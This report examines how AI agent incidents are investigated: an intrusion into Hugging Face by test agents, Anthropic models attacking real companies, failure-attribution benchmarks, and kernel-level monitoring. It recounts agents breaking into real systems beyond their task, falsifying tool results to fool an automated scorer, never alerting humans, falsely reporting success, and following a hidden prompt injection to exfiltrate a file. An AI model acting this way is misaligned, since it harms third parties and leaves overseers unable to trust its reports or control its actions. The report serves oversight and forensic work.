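On the second visit, the researchers tested how much of the attack was covered by the roughly 285 transcripts they had at the time. They drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the researchers could match only three of those to an agent. OpenAI searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and matched six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

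OpenAI had collected those transcripts by searching for known signs of the intrusion, such as the names of Hugging Face's internal systems. A search like that tends to find agents that did what investigators already knew about. For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and collected every transcript from ExploitGym runs between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the board's location. This produced nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the researchers already had.

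They repeated the test on the larger set, tracing 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that posted them and six more to a likely or certain author. They concluded that agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. The difference comes from incomplete transcripts. Some broke off early, and others lost recent activity when an agent's container, the isolated environment it worked in, was reset to an earlier state. A reset also erased the agent's memory of that period. One agent remarked in its reasoning text on finding messages on the board that it did not remember sending.

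This measurement of the coverage gap is unusually good, and it was possible only because the agents had left two records of the same activity. Researchers can use a sample from the board to identify authors missing from the transcripts, but not to find conversations that took place elsewhere. Agents also passed information through other parts of the package server and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on the server, a figure the researchers found plausible but did not check carefully.

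### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the three researchers could not read them in six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often delegated parts of it to subagents. The researchers ran twelve searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or deleting messages. They then examined selected passages themselves.

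The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the researchers did not notice the omission for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say they could not have done the investigation in the time available without AI.

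The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents on the board had approved it.

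GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The researchers found no sign that it lied, but they could not rule this out. Their accounts of individual agents are therefore less certain than their count of messages, which rests on simple text patterns that anyone with the data could check. Hugging Face avoided this conflict of interest by accident, because the filters led it to use another company's model.

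### What reasoning and messages added

Hugging Face inferred that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to their test. The inference was sensible because the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. OpenAI's report gives much the same motive.

The transcripts suggest a different main motive, which was to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. About 60 had this as their main aim, while about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The motives overlapped, since 89 of the 100 showed some interest in solutions or past attempts. The researchers also did not have time to check the classifications in detail. But many agents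 had already concluded that their own task was impossible, which would make a stolen solution much less useful.

The reasoning also showed that the attack was based partly on a mistaken belief. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a flag, a piece of secret data that proves it has broken into the target. Within hours of starting the board, agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They did not simply submit them, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so hundreds of agents were attacking Hugging Face partly to learn about a check that was not running, which Hugging Face's logs could not have shown.

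Messages showed how the agents divided the work. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number that OpenAI has redacted, sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it, sometimes through several intermediaries. Once the attack on Hugging Face was under way, other agents took the lead and assigned newcomers to particular parts of it.

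Hugging Face's daily count of recovered actions fell by about half between 11 and 12 July. The transcripts help to explain the drop, because they show that a large share of the agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. The researchers don't know why the agents stopped but suspect that some outside process shut them down. An investigator with only the daily counts might have thought that the attacker had met resistance or found what it wanted.

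Transcripts can also contain actions that an agent considered but did not take. One agent found that it could send email from the sandbox and asked the board whether to write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. The first agent complied, so there was no email for Hugging Face's logs to record.

Across all the transcripts, the researchers found between three and six cases in which an agent considered whether to alert a human to the hacking or cheating, and none in which an agent tried to. Yet agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This is strong evidence of what the agents were prepared to do, although it covers only the thoughts they wrote down.

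### What Hugging Face's own logs added

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end time for each run but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated these from places where an agent saw the real time, such as in a reply from a website. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 tool calls so the researchers could check this method. Hugging Face had timestamped records from its own platform and could tell, to the minute, when the first and last actions it recovered took place.

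Only Hugging Face could establish the extent of the damage. A transcript may show that an agent requested a file and received something, but the owner's records are needed to determine what the file was, whether it belonged to a customer, and whether anyone changed the original. Hugging Face could report that its published software was clean because it could inspect it. Wijk and colleagues relied on Hugging Face and OpenAI for some of the technical details of the intrusion.

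The victim's logs can also cover periods missing from a transcript. A program that an agent had left running sent one of the 100 sampled messages about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. If such a program had contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face's servers could have recorded the contact even if OpenAI's transcript was incomplete.

However, the agents had gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face, and noze lists "cleanup" among their activities on the final day. Hugging Face therefore could not assume that every log on the affected machines was intact.

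Hugging Face's first disclosure also mentions separating real damage from "decoy activity". The transcripts contain very little reasoning about deceiving humans, so some of the apparent decoys may have been failed or duplicated attempts by poorly coordinated agents. This is a guess, but the two groups could test it by matching Hugging Face's clusters with individual transcripts.

### Which records the agents altered

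At least a fifth of the agents in the set expressed a clear interest in changing their transcripts, because they expected the scorer to read them. The two reports published on 26 August seem to disagree about whether any succeeded. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

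In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed the word REAL and then made the computer wait. The transcript instead shows the word SPOOFTEST, returned immediately, because the command in the transcript never ran. Nobody had edited the transcript, which accurately recorded a false result.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the word "logs", which could refer to several records:

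| Record | What Wijk and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Log files inside an agent's own container | Agents edited or deleted some of them, with no effect on the transcripts, which came from a separate source |
| Tool calls and results as they entered the transcript | At least 96 transcripts contain falsified entries |
| Transcript entries already stored | No successful edits or deletions found up to 13 July |
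| Reasoning text | No evidence that agents manipulated it to fool the scorer |

OpenAI's statement fits the findings on the container files and on stored entries. It fits the findings on tool results only if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a record of what the agents ran other than the transcripts the researchers read. If they use the same transcripts, some of what they read was false. OpenAI probably meant that no agent had rewritten the stored record, but it did not say which logs it was referring to. An auditor with an unaltered transcript can still be wrong about which command ran, because an entry can be false when it is first written. A signature on a stored log would expose later edits but not such an entry.

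Wijk and colleagues provide some support for OpenAI's more reassuring view. All the falsified results they found were small, obvious tests, and an attentive monitor could have noticed the preparations for them in the transcripts. The agents' reasoning about tampering concerned the automated scorer, not human investigators, as OpenAI also reports.

However, the count of 96 is a minimum. The researchers' earlier search for deception missed all the falsified results, which they found only on the third visit. The later search also missed a known case involving the agent that had started the board. More careful falsification would have been harder to find. The researchers doubt that any agent hid a large falsification, because they would expect to see some medium-sized attempts too, but they cannot rule it out.

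The message board also had weaknesses. Any agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this. The researchers could usually confirm who wrote a message by finding it in that agent's transcript. They also saw agents try and fail to delete or edit messages. But OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of the machines that hosted it, and the researchers had no transcripts from that day.

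### Anthropic's search of its old transcripts

OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to review existing transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. The review began two days after the disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that staff reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations in total.

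Anthropic found possible cases on the first day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day, 24 July, it had identified all three incidents. The earliest dated from April, so at least one had gone unrecognised for between 85 and 114 days, depending on its exact date. The evidence had been in the transcripts, and Anthropic took about a day to find it once it knew what to look for.

The models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, although Anthropic's instructions told them they had none. They had not escaped from a sealed environment. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and obtained several hundred rows of data from a live database. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research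 model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The reasoning text shows differences between three cases that might look much alike in a victim's logs. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and continued anyway. Mythos 5 considered early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. The research model concluded late in its run that its target had nothing to do with the test, and stopped. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents cannot establish that newer models behave better.

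On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and two of the three affected organisations, but it had not yet managed to reach the third. Neither of the two had noticed the intrusions. By contrast, automated security systems at the online registry where Mythos 5 had published its package removed the package after about an hour. Removing it did not require identifying the uploader as an AI model or working out why the model had uploaded it.

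Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have monitored the tests as they ran and reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Occasional spot checks would probably not have been enough. With six such runs among 141,006, reading 1,000 random transcripts would have given a reviewer about a 4% chance of seeing at least one. A 50% chance would have required reading more than 15,000.

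## Finding the agent responsible for a failure in a complete log

Anthropic's staff could search their old transcripts quickly because they knew what to look for, but people who debug a multi-agent system often know only that the result was wrong. They then have to work out which agent caused the task to fail, and at which step, which is called failure attribution. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well people and models can do this with the full log of a failed run. Models are fairly good at identifying the agent but bad at identifying the step, and experts often disagree about the step.

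### The decisive error in Who&When

The best-known test is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Of these, 126 come from teams of agents that a program had assembled for a particular question, and their logs are at most ten steps long. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system with up to five agents for jobs such as browsing the web and reading files. Its logs have up to 130 steps.

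A failed run may contain several mistakes, and some of them do no harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore define a decisive error by asking what would have happened without it. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a run τ in which agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust the later steps so that they are correct too. If the new run is τ(i,t), the mistake is decisive when:

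Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i,t)) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts as the answer.

Three experts read the logs and judged what a correction would have done, without producing the corrected runs. Each took a third of the logs, named one agent and one step in each, explained the choice and marked any doubts. They discussed the doubtful cases until they all agreed, then checked one another's work. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their annotations. The work took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per log. If a browsing agent had failed to find something, for example, an expert had to visit the websites to see whether the information was there.

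The experts' written instructions differ slightly from the formula. If several agents had made mistakes, the experts were to choose the agent with the most serious one, which might not be the earliest decisive error. They had to pick an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake. A model's answer may therefore be reasonable even when it differs from such a label.

### Three ways to read the same log

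Zhang and colleagues tested three methods, mainly with GPT-4o. In the first, the model reads the whole log at once and names an agent and a step. In the second, it reads one step at a time, with everything before it, and stops at the first step it labels a mistake. In the third, a binary search, the model predicts which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left.

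The table averages their results over short and long logs, and over tests in which the model had the correct answer to the original question and tests in which it did not.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

Reading the whole log at once was the most accurate way to find the agent, but it was the least accurate way to find the step and did worse than guessing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model needs a broad view to compare agents but has trouble picking out one detail in a long text. The step-by-step method lacks that broad view, because the model must judge each step before seeing what it led to. It also uses more tokens, because the model rereads the earlier steps each time. On the Magentic-One logs it used about 88,000 tokens,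 against 17,000 for reading the whole log once.

Long logs were much harder. On the Magentic-One runs, no single method found the right step more than 9% of the time with GPT-4o, and accuracy was close to zero for logs of more than 90 steps. Combining two methods helped a little. The model found the right step in 12% of cases when it first named an agent from the whole log and then checked only that agent's steps.

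An engineer may not need the exact step that caused a failure. When GPT-4o read the whole log, it came within five steps of the correct one in 43% of the Magentic-One runs. All three methods correctly identified the browsing agent as responsible for the most failures overall. A company could use such a tool to decide which agent to repair first, but it would be unsafe to rely on one to decide who was responsible for a particular $440 refund.

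The step-by-step method also did better on the short logs when it had the right answer to the original question, finding the mistake in 25.5% of cases rather than 15.3%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that people investigating real failures often don't have the right answer, and leaves it out of most of its tests.

### Agreement on what went wrong

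People agree more about what kind of failure occurred than about where it happened. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST, 2025) sorts failures into 14 types under three headings: poor specification of the task or the agents' roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Six experts studied runs from seven popular frameworks and refined the definitions by repeatedly testing their agreement. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Aegis* (2025), a later project that used the MAST categories, reports that a language model applying the same definitions reached a kappa of 0.77 with the human experts.

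MAST describes a run as a whole, however, so a label such as "ignored another agent's input" does not identify the message or show that it mattered. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) quotes the MAST study's finding that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs", so a verification failure in a failed run is not necessarily the cause. The MAST study also tested changes to system design, which improved results by 9.4% and 15.6%, but these tests did not confirm the labels on individual runs.

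The categories may also fit some systems badly. MAST's experts worked with agents that shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that three of the 14 failure types, including loss of the conversation history, do not arise in the same way when each agent keeps its own context. Agents that belong to different companies would often keep separate contexts.

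*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a different task, which is to find every error in a trace and classify it. The dataset has 148 traces in OpenTelemetry's format, some from a manager agent working with a search agent and some from a single coding agent. Four annotators marked 841 errors, an average of between five and six per trace. Annotation and checking took almost two hours per trace. Reviewers went over a subset of the traces and changed the labels on between 5% and 6% of the spans, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement. But the reviewers could see the existing labels, and people tend to leave a plausible label alone, so independent annotators might have agreed less.

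The best model in the original test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly identified both the location and the category of only 18% of errors in the research traces and 5% in the coding traces. It found the right location 55% of the time in the research traces, so classification was a large part of the difficulty. Length was also a problem, since the coding traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens and three of the eight models could not process them. To address this, *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) assesses each span separately instead of giving a model the entire trace.

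### Models trained to find the faulty step

Most of the figures so far are for general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025. In 2026, several groups trained smaller models specifically for attribution. *StepFinder* (2026) treats the log as a sequence and gives extra weight to early steps. On Who&When's long logs, it improved on the step-by-step method by more than 200%. Tripling the 7% to 9% accuracy that Zhang and colleagues measured gives only 21% to 26%, so it would still miss most of the decisive steps.

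*ASCon* (2026) reports much higher scores on its own main test, with 82% for identifying the agent and 64% for the step. The gap is still almost 18 percentage points. The paper used Who&When only to test how well its method carried over to unfamiliar data.

Training such models takes far more examples than three experts can annotate. Aegis therefore inserted known errors into runs and collected 9,533 of these runs. When experts classified a sample without seeing the inserted error type, their agreement with the automatic labels had a kappa of 0.81. However, a model may act differently when it starts a task again. If a researcher regenerates the whole run to insert an error at step 20, the first 19 steps may change too, so the new run may differ from the original by more than the inserted error and its effects. Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, avoids this by repeating the original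 steps exactly up to the inserted error. It has 12,326 labels made this way.

### An omission that surfaces as a tool error

In this invented case, the online shop from the refund example has to send a replacement kettle to a customer who has moved from Leeds to Oslo.

| Step | Agent | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks the order agent for the customer's address |
| 2 | Order agent | Opens the customer's record, which gives a street, a postcode and Norway |
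| 3 | Order agent | Reports the street and postcode but leaves out the country |
| 4 | Orchestrator | Tells the shipping agent to book a courier to that address |
| 5 | Shipping agent | Calls the booking tool, which assumes the UK and returns "invalid postcode" |
| 6 | Shipping agent | Tries again and gets the same error |
| 7 | Orchestrator | Tells the customer that delivery is impossible |

This log is complete. An engineer who searches it for errors will find steps 5 and 6, which both point to the shipping agent. Step 3 looks like a success because the order agent answered the question it was asked. An omission doesn't produce a log entry, so the engineer can find this one only by comparing what the order agent read with what it passed on.

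A model reading step by step reaches the omission before anything in the log has shown that the country matters. Zhang and colleagues also instructed the model, in their prompt for this method, to avoid being overly critical. A model reading the whole log sees the tool error and has to trace it back past two agents that did nothing obviously wrong.

The pattern is common in real logs. *EAIR* (2026) describes an audit in which GPT-5.6 Sol examined 100 of the MAST traces. In several frameworks, one agent's error, uncertainty or constraint got lost when it handed over the work, and the next agent treated what it received as fact. By the time a tool returns an error, the agent that called it may be two or three handovers away from the mistake.

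*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a finding by Naagarajan and Streif that always blaming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing test suites. On the failures where a rerun could confirm the decisive step, this method did little better than chance. A tool may therefore score well on those suites only because it has learned where annotators tend to put the label.

### Rerunning the task with one step changed

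If step 3 caused the failure, a better step 3 would have led to delivery. An engineer can test this by restoring the system to its state just before step 3, adding the country to the order agent's report and letting the agents continue. Because the agents may act differently each time, the engineer runs five continuations with the corrected report and five with the original as a control. The results here are invented too.

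| Change | Deliveries after the change | Deliveries with the original step |
|---|---|---|
| Step 3: the order agent includes Norway | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 4: the orchestrator asks for the country | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 5: the shipping agent asks for the country | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Step 6: the shipping agent waits an hour before trying again | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In the last row, waiting did not help, which rules out a temporary fault in the courier's system. The other three changes all worked, so three explanations remain.

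The engineer has to choose the corrections carefully. If step 5 became a booking to Norway, the kettle would arrive, but only because the engineer had supplied a fact that the shipping agent did not have. Having the agent ask for the country is a fairer correction. The result also depends on what happens in the later steps. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) corrects one action and then lets the same agents carry on, so they may make another mistake. In Who&When's formula, the later steps become correct too. If a run contained two independent mistakes, correcting the first would usually save the run under Who&When's definition but not under that of *Who Broke the System?*

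*CausalFlow* (2026) automates the search. A language model proposes several replacements for a step, the system reruns everything after it, and the step counts as responsible if at least one replacement leads to success. However, a rerun can succeed by chance. If a task succeeds in 20% of reruns whatever anyone changes, the chance of at least one success with five replacements is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so a step that had no effect on the outcome would usually count as responsible. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) instead measures how far a step shifts the whole distribution of outcomes. When steps interact, it divides responsibility among them using Shapley values, which average what each step adds over the different orders of including the steps. The evidence for this method so far comes from artificial cases with known causes.

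*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, a method for multi-agent systems that keeps the conversation fixed up to one agent's decision, tries different messages from that agent, and compares the results. In the kettle case, this would test the order agent's report directly.

### Results with current models

Canale and Soulis score a diagnosis by rerunning the failed task with one action changed. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. Another model receives the log of a failed run and may change one action. The software restores the exact state before that step, checking that every recorded observation comes out identical, and the original agent continues from the changed action five times. The score is the success rate with the change minus the success rate when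 the agent's own action is reinserted at the same step. Text fields such as "reason" are blanked so that the diagnosing model cannot use them to pass instructions to the agent.

The control was necessary because the agent succeeded in 28% of continuations even when the software picked a step at random and changed nothing. Without it, all of those successes would have been credited to the diagnosis.

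Thirteen current models each diagnosed 62 failures, with logs averaging 66 steps. The largest improvement was 51 percentage points, from Grok 4.7, and the smallest was 32. The differences between models were too uncertain to rank them, and there were five failures that no model repaired. Still, a current model that can change one action rescues roughly a third to a half of these runs, which is much better than one would expect from the Who&When figures.

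The two sets of results are not directly comparable. Each run in ReplayRCA had a single agent, so the responsible agent was already known. Canale and Soulis also kept only failures that recurred when the agent tried again, because a rerun provides little information about a mistake that usually does not happen. A model also gets credit for any change that works, even if the change does not address the original cause.

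Defaulting to the last step was a poor choice here too. GPT-6.1 Sol improved results by 45 points when it could choose which step to change, and by 28 when it had to change the final one. But models that chose the final step themselves were usually right, and 90% of the continuations then succeeded. In those runs the agent had often just left out one action at the end. The last step is sometimes the cause, but a reader needs a reason other than its position to think so.

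In the same experiment, five models also monitored runs live, without knowing which would fail, and could replace one irreversible action before it took effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 46 points live and 47 when auditing finished runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 31 live and 45 afterwards. GPT-6.1 Sol often stepped in too early and told the agent to read another document, after which the agent could still make the same mistake. A company that chose its monitor by how well it explained past failures might therefore pick a model that is worse at preventing them.

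Few companies can rerun a failure this cleanly. Real payments have already gone out, websites may have changed, and the provider may have withdrawn the model. The METR and Redwood researchers could not have rerun the July intrusion because OpenAI had cut off access to the prototype. A company can prepare by saving the state of its systems at each handover and keeping a test copy that doesn't send real refunds or emails. Otherwise, it has to rely on someone's judgement of what the agents would have done.

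### Failures with several causes

In the kettle case, any of three agents could have prevented the failure. Who&When's rule would assign the failure to the order agent because its mistake came first, and would count a model's answer as wrong if it named the orchestrator. Yet the easiest fix might be to make the country a required field in the booking tool, which would catch the same omission from any agent. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure for this reason. Wang and colleagues write in their survey of agent operations that poor planning at the start, such as a missing subtask, often cannot be traced to a single faulty agent.

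In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much experts disagree when they don't have to settle on one answer. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16% were marked by all three, and 56% by just one. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept writing code.

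Next, In and colleagues asked models to rank the suspicious steps and compared the rankings with the experts' votes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the short logs and 0.44 on the long ones. Random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. They attribute the models' poor results on Who&When to the benchmark's design rather than to a lack of ability.

That claim is too strong, because the models changed as well as the scoring, and a score of 0.44 on long logs leaves plenty of room for mistakes. Some of the disagreement may also come from how strict each expert was, since a lenient expert can mark fewer steps while explaining the failure the same way. Still, the votes show that a single label hides a lot of disagreement among reasonable readers, which accounts for part of a model's apparent error rate.

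In one of the retailer's failed refund cases, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email, or none that met the requirements, at step 43 of 44. Nine models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one in five for the original. Two others had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised its success from none to three in five. Both diagnoses have some support, although five attempts is a small sample. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed a refund at step 42, and success fell from three in five to none. A benchmark with one correct answer would have marked the order lookup and the refund change equally wrong, although the lookup helped and the refund change did harm.

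The choice of score changes which model looks best. Canale and Soulis calculated how often each model chose the step that most of the others had chosen. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on this measure, with 87% agreement, but only eighth at repairing the runs.

Reruns cannot identify the responsible agent when several different corrections would each prevent the failure. In the kettle case, an auditor would still have to decide whether the order agent was supposed to report the country or the shipping agent was supposed to check it. A complete transcript of their messages may not be enough to decide this if nobody kept each agent's instructions.

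## Checking agents' reports against operating-system records

Failure attribution begins once someone knows that a task has failed. Often the only information about the outcome is the agent's own report, which may be wrong. Auditors can check that report against records the agent did not write, such as the operating system's records of which programs ran and which files they opened.

### Reports that did not match the system

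In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own virtual machines and email accounts, and access to a chat server. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5 and could execute almost any command on their machines. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

One researcher shared a secret by email with an agent called Ash, then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so with the researcher's approval it tried to reset the whole account. It reported "Email account RESET completed", but it had erased only the email setup on its own machine. Ash's owner could still see the message on the email provider's website, and Ash could no longer use its email.

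In another case, a researcher asked Ash to keep checking whether a file was up to date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced "Setup Complete!" Later, after a privacy complaint, it told a researcher that "the record is gone". It had removed people's names from its memory files, but the names were still in the conversation that the model was reading.

Each time, Ash's messages would have misled anyone who relied on them. A list of running processes would have shown the endless scripts, but not the email, which was on the provider's servers, or the names, which were in the text sent to the model.

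The study also describes a long delay in detecting a conversation that was on the chat server the whole time. A researcher had told Ash and another agent to reply to each other's messages, and they continued for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens.

An agent can also report that things are worse than they are. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database during a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent admitted the deletion but wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier version. He announced that he could in a post of 18 July, which LatestLY reproduces. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) also accuses the service of faking data in its headline.

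Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating development databases from live ones. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement from the agent. He had needed to know which earlier versions of the database still existed. Even a perfect transcript would not have helped, because it would have contained the same false statement.

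### How often agents report success after failing

Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how common they are. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families, in which software had checked the final state of a database. The agents failed in 1,730 runs. In 616 of those, or 6% of all runs, the agent claimed in its last message that it had done the job.

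The rate of false success reports varied widely by setting. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, a simulated customer could check the state independently. This suggests that a second observer discourages false reports or corrects them early, although the telecom tasks may have differed in other ways. In AppWorld, a test involving personal apps, agents using older models such as GPT-4o reported success in 75.8% of the failed runs that ended with an explicit status.

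Newer agents make the same mistake. *RUIBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on robot tasks, found that 82.1% of Claude Code's failed attempts and 70.9% of Codex's ended with the agent claiming it had completed the task. The agents had often already received evidence that the claim was false. On 23 of the tasks, a fresh judge that saw only the agent's final images identified 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

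An orchestrator can pass on a subagent's false report. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The user may then receive a confident summary from an agent that never saw the failed action.

### Capturing an agent's activity from the kernel

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) built AgentSight, a tool that records what an agent does without relying on the agent's own logs. It works from the kernel, the core of the operating system, whereas the logging package by AlSayyad and colleagues runs inside the agent's program. A program must go through the kernel to start another program, open a file or connect to a network.

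AgentSight uses eBPF, a Linux technology for running small monitoring programs inside the kernel. An administrator attaches a program to a type of event, and the kernel runs it each time that event occurs. Because a faulty program in the kernel could crash the machine, a verifier checks each program before Linux loads it. The verifier rejects any program it cannot prove will finish and use memory safely (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026, *Agent-Warden*).

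AgentSight first captures the agent's traffic with the model. This traffic is encrypted on the network, so the tool attaches to the functions that encrypt and decrypt it. It copies each request just before encryption and each response just after decryption. Responses often arrive in fragments, which the tool puts back together.

At the same time, other eBPF programs record when a process starts another process, runs a program, opens a file or makes a network connection. A busy machine produces far too many of these events to keep, so AgentSight tracks which processes belong to the agent, including those started by its other processes. The kernel discards events from all other processes before they reach the rest of the tool.

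AgentSight then links the model's responses to the system events, using three kinds of evidence:

- **Ancestry:** the process descends from the agent.
- **Time:** the event follows a model response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Content:** a command, filename or web address in the response also appears in the event.

Finally, a second language model reads the linked events and writes an assessment with a confidence score.

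Across three coding tasks, AgentSight slowed the agent by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. A year later, *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported slowdowns of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on similar tasks, also an average of 2.9%. The slowdown appears to be small, though these figures come from only three and five runs per task. They also exclude the time a person waits for the second model's assessment, which Zheng and colleagues do not report. AgentSight can therefore collect events almost immediately and still take a long time to detect a problem.

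### What AgentSight found

In the first of three case studies, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a program. The instructions that came with the program led the agent to a web page containing a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and ran a command that looked like part of the build. The command read a system file listing the machine's user accounts and sent the file to an outside server.

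AgentSight captured 521 events, merged them into 37 and connected the web page to the theft of the file. The second model classified the actions as inconsistent with the task. An application log might have contained the command, but it would normally have recorded only one successful tool call, not the file access and network connection that followed.

In the second case, an agent kept calling a search tool with the wrong arguments and getting the same error. AgentSight detected the loop, but a good application log would also have contained the repeated calls. AgentSight's main advantage here is that it works when an agent's developer has provided no such log.

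The third case involved six agents working on the same software project. AgentSight produced 3,153 events after linking, which showed that the agents responsible for the user interface and for testing sometimes waited for files that other processes had locked. In each agent's own log, such a wait could look like a slow command or a series of failed attempts. Finding the cause requires comparing several agents' use of the same files.

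Zheng and colleagues suggest that clearer roles could save time and money, but they did not rerun the project to test this. They also do not report how many correct links AgentSight missed or how often it raised false alarms. The cases show what the tool can find, but a company could not use them to estimate how much it would miss.

### Following one command to a changed file

Suppose, in another invented case, that the online shop uses a coding agent to maintain its website. The model responds with a tool call to run `bash update_prices.sh`. The script starts a Python program, which opens the shop's price list for writing. With a window of 500 milliseconds, AgentSight would have this evidence:

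| Time after response | Event | Ancestry | Time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | The agent starts a shell with `bash update_prices.sh` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 180 ms | The shell starts a Python program | Yes | Yes | No |
| 900 ms | The Python program opens `prices.csv` for writing | Yes | No | No |

By the third event, only ancestry connects the price list to the model's response, but that is enough in this case. An investigator can also see that the program opened the file, but may need an earlier copy to find out what the program changed.

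Process ancestry is less useful when several agents run inside one program. If two subagents receive responses within the same half second, their commands may have the same parent process. The investigator then has to match commands to responses by their content, but the Python program's name appears in neither response.

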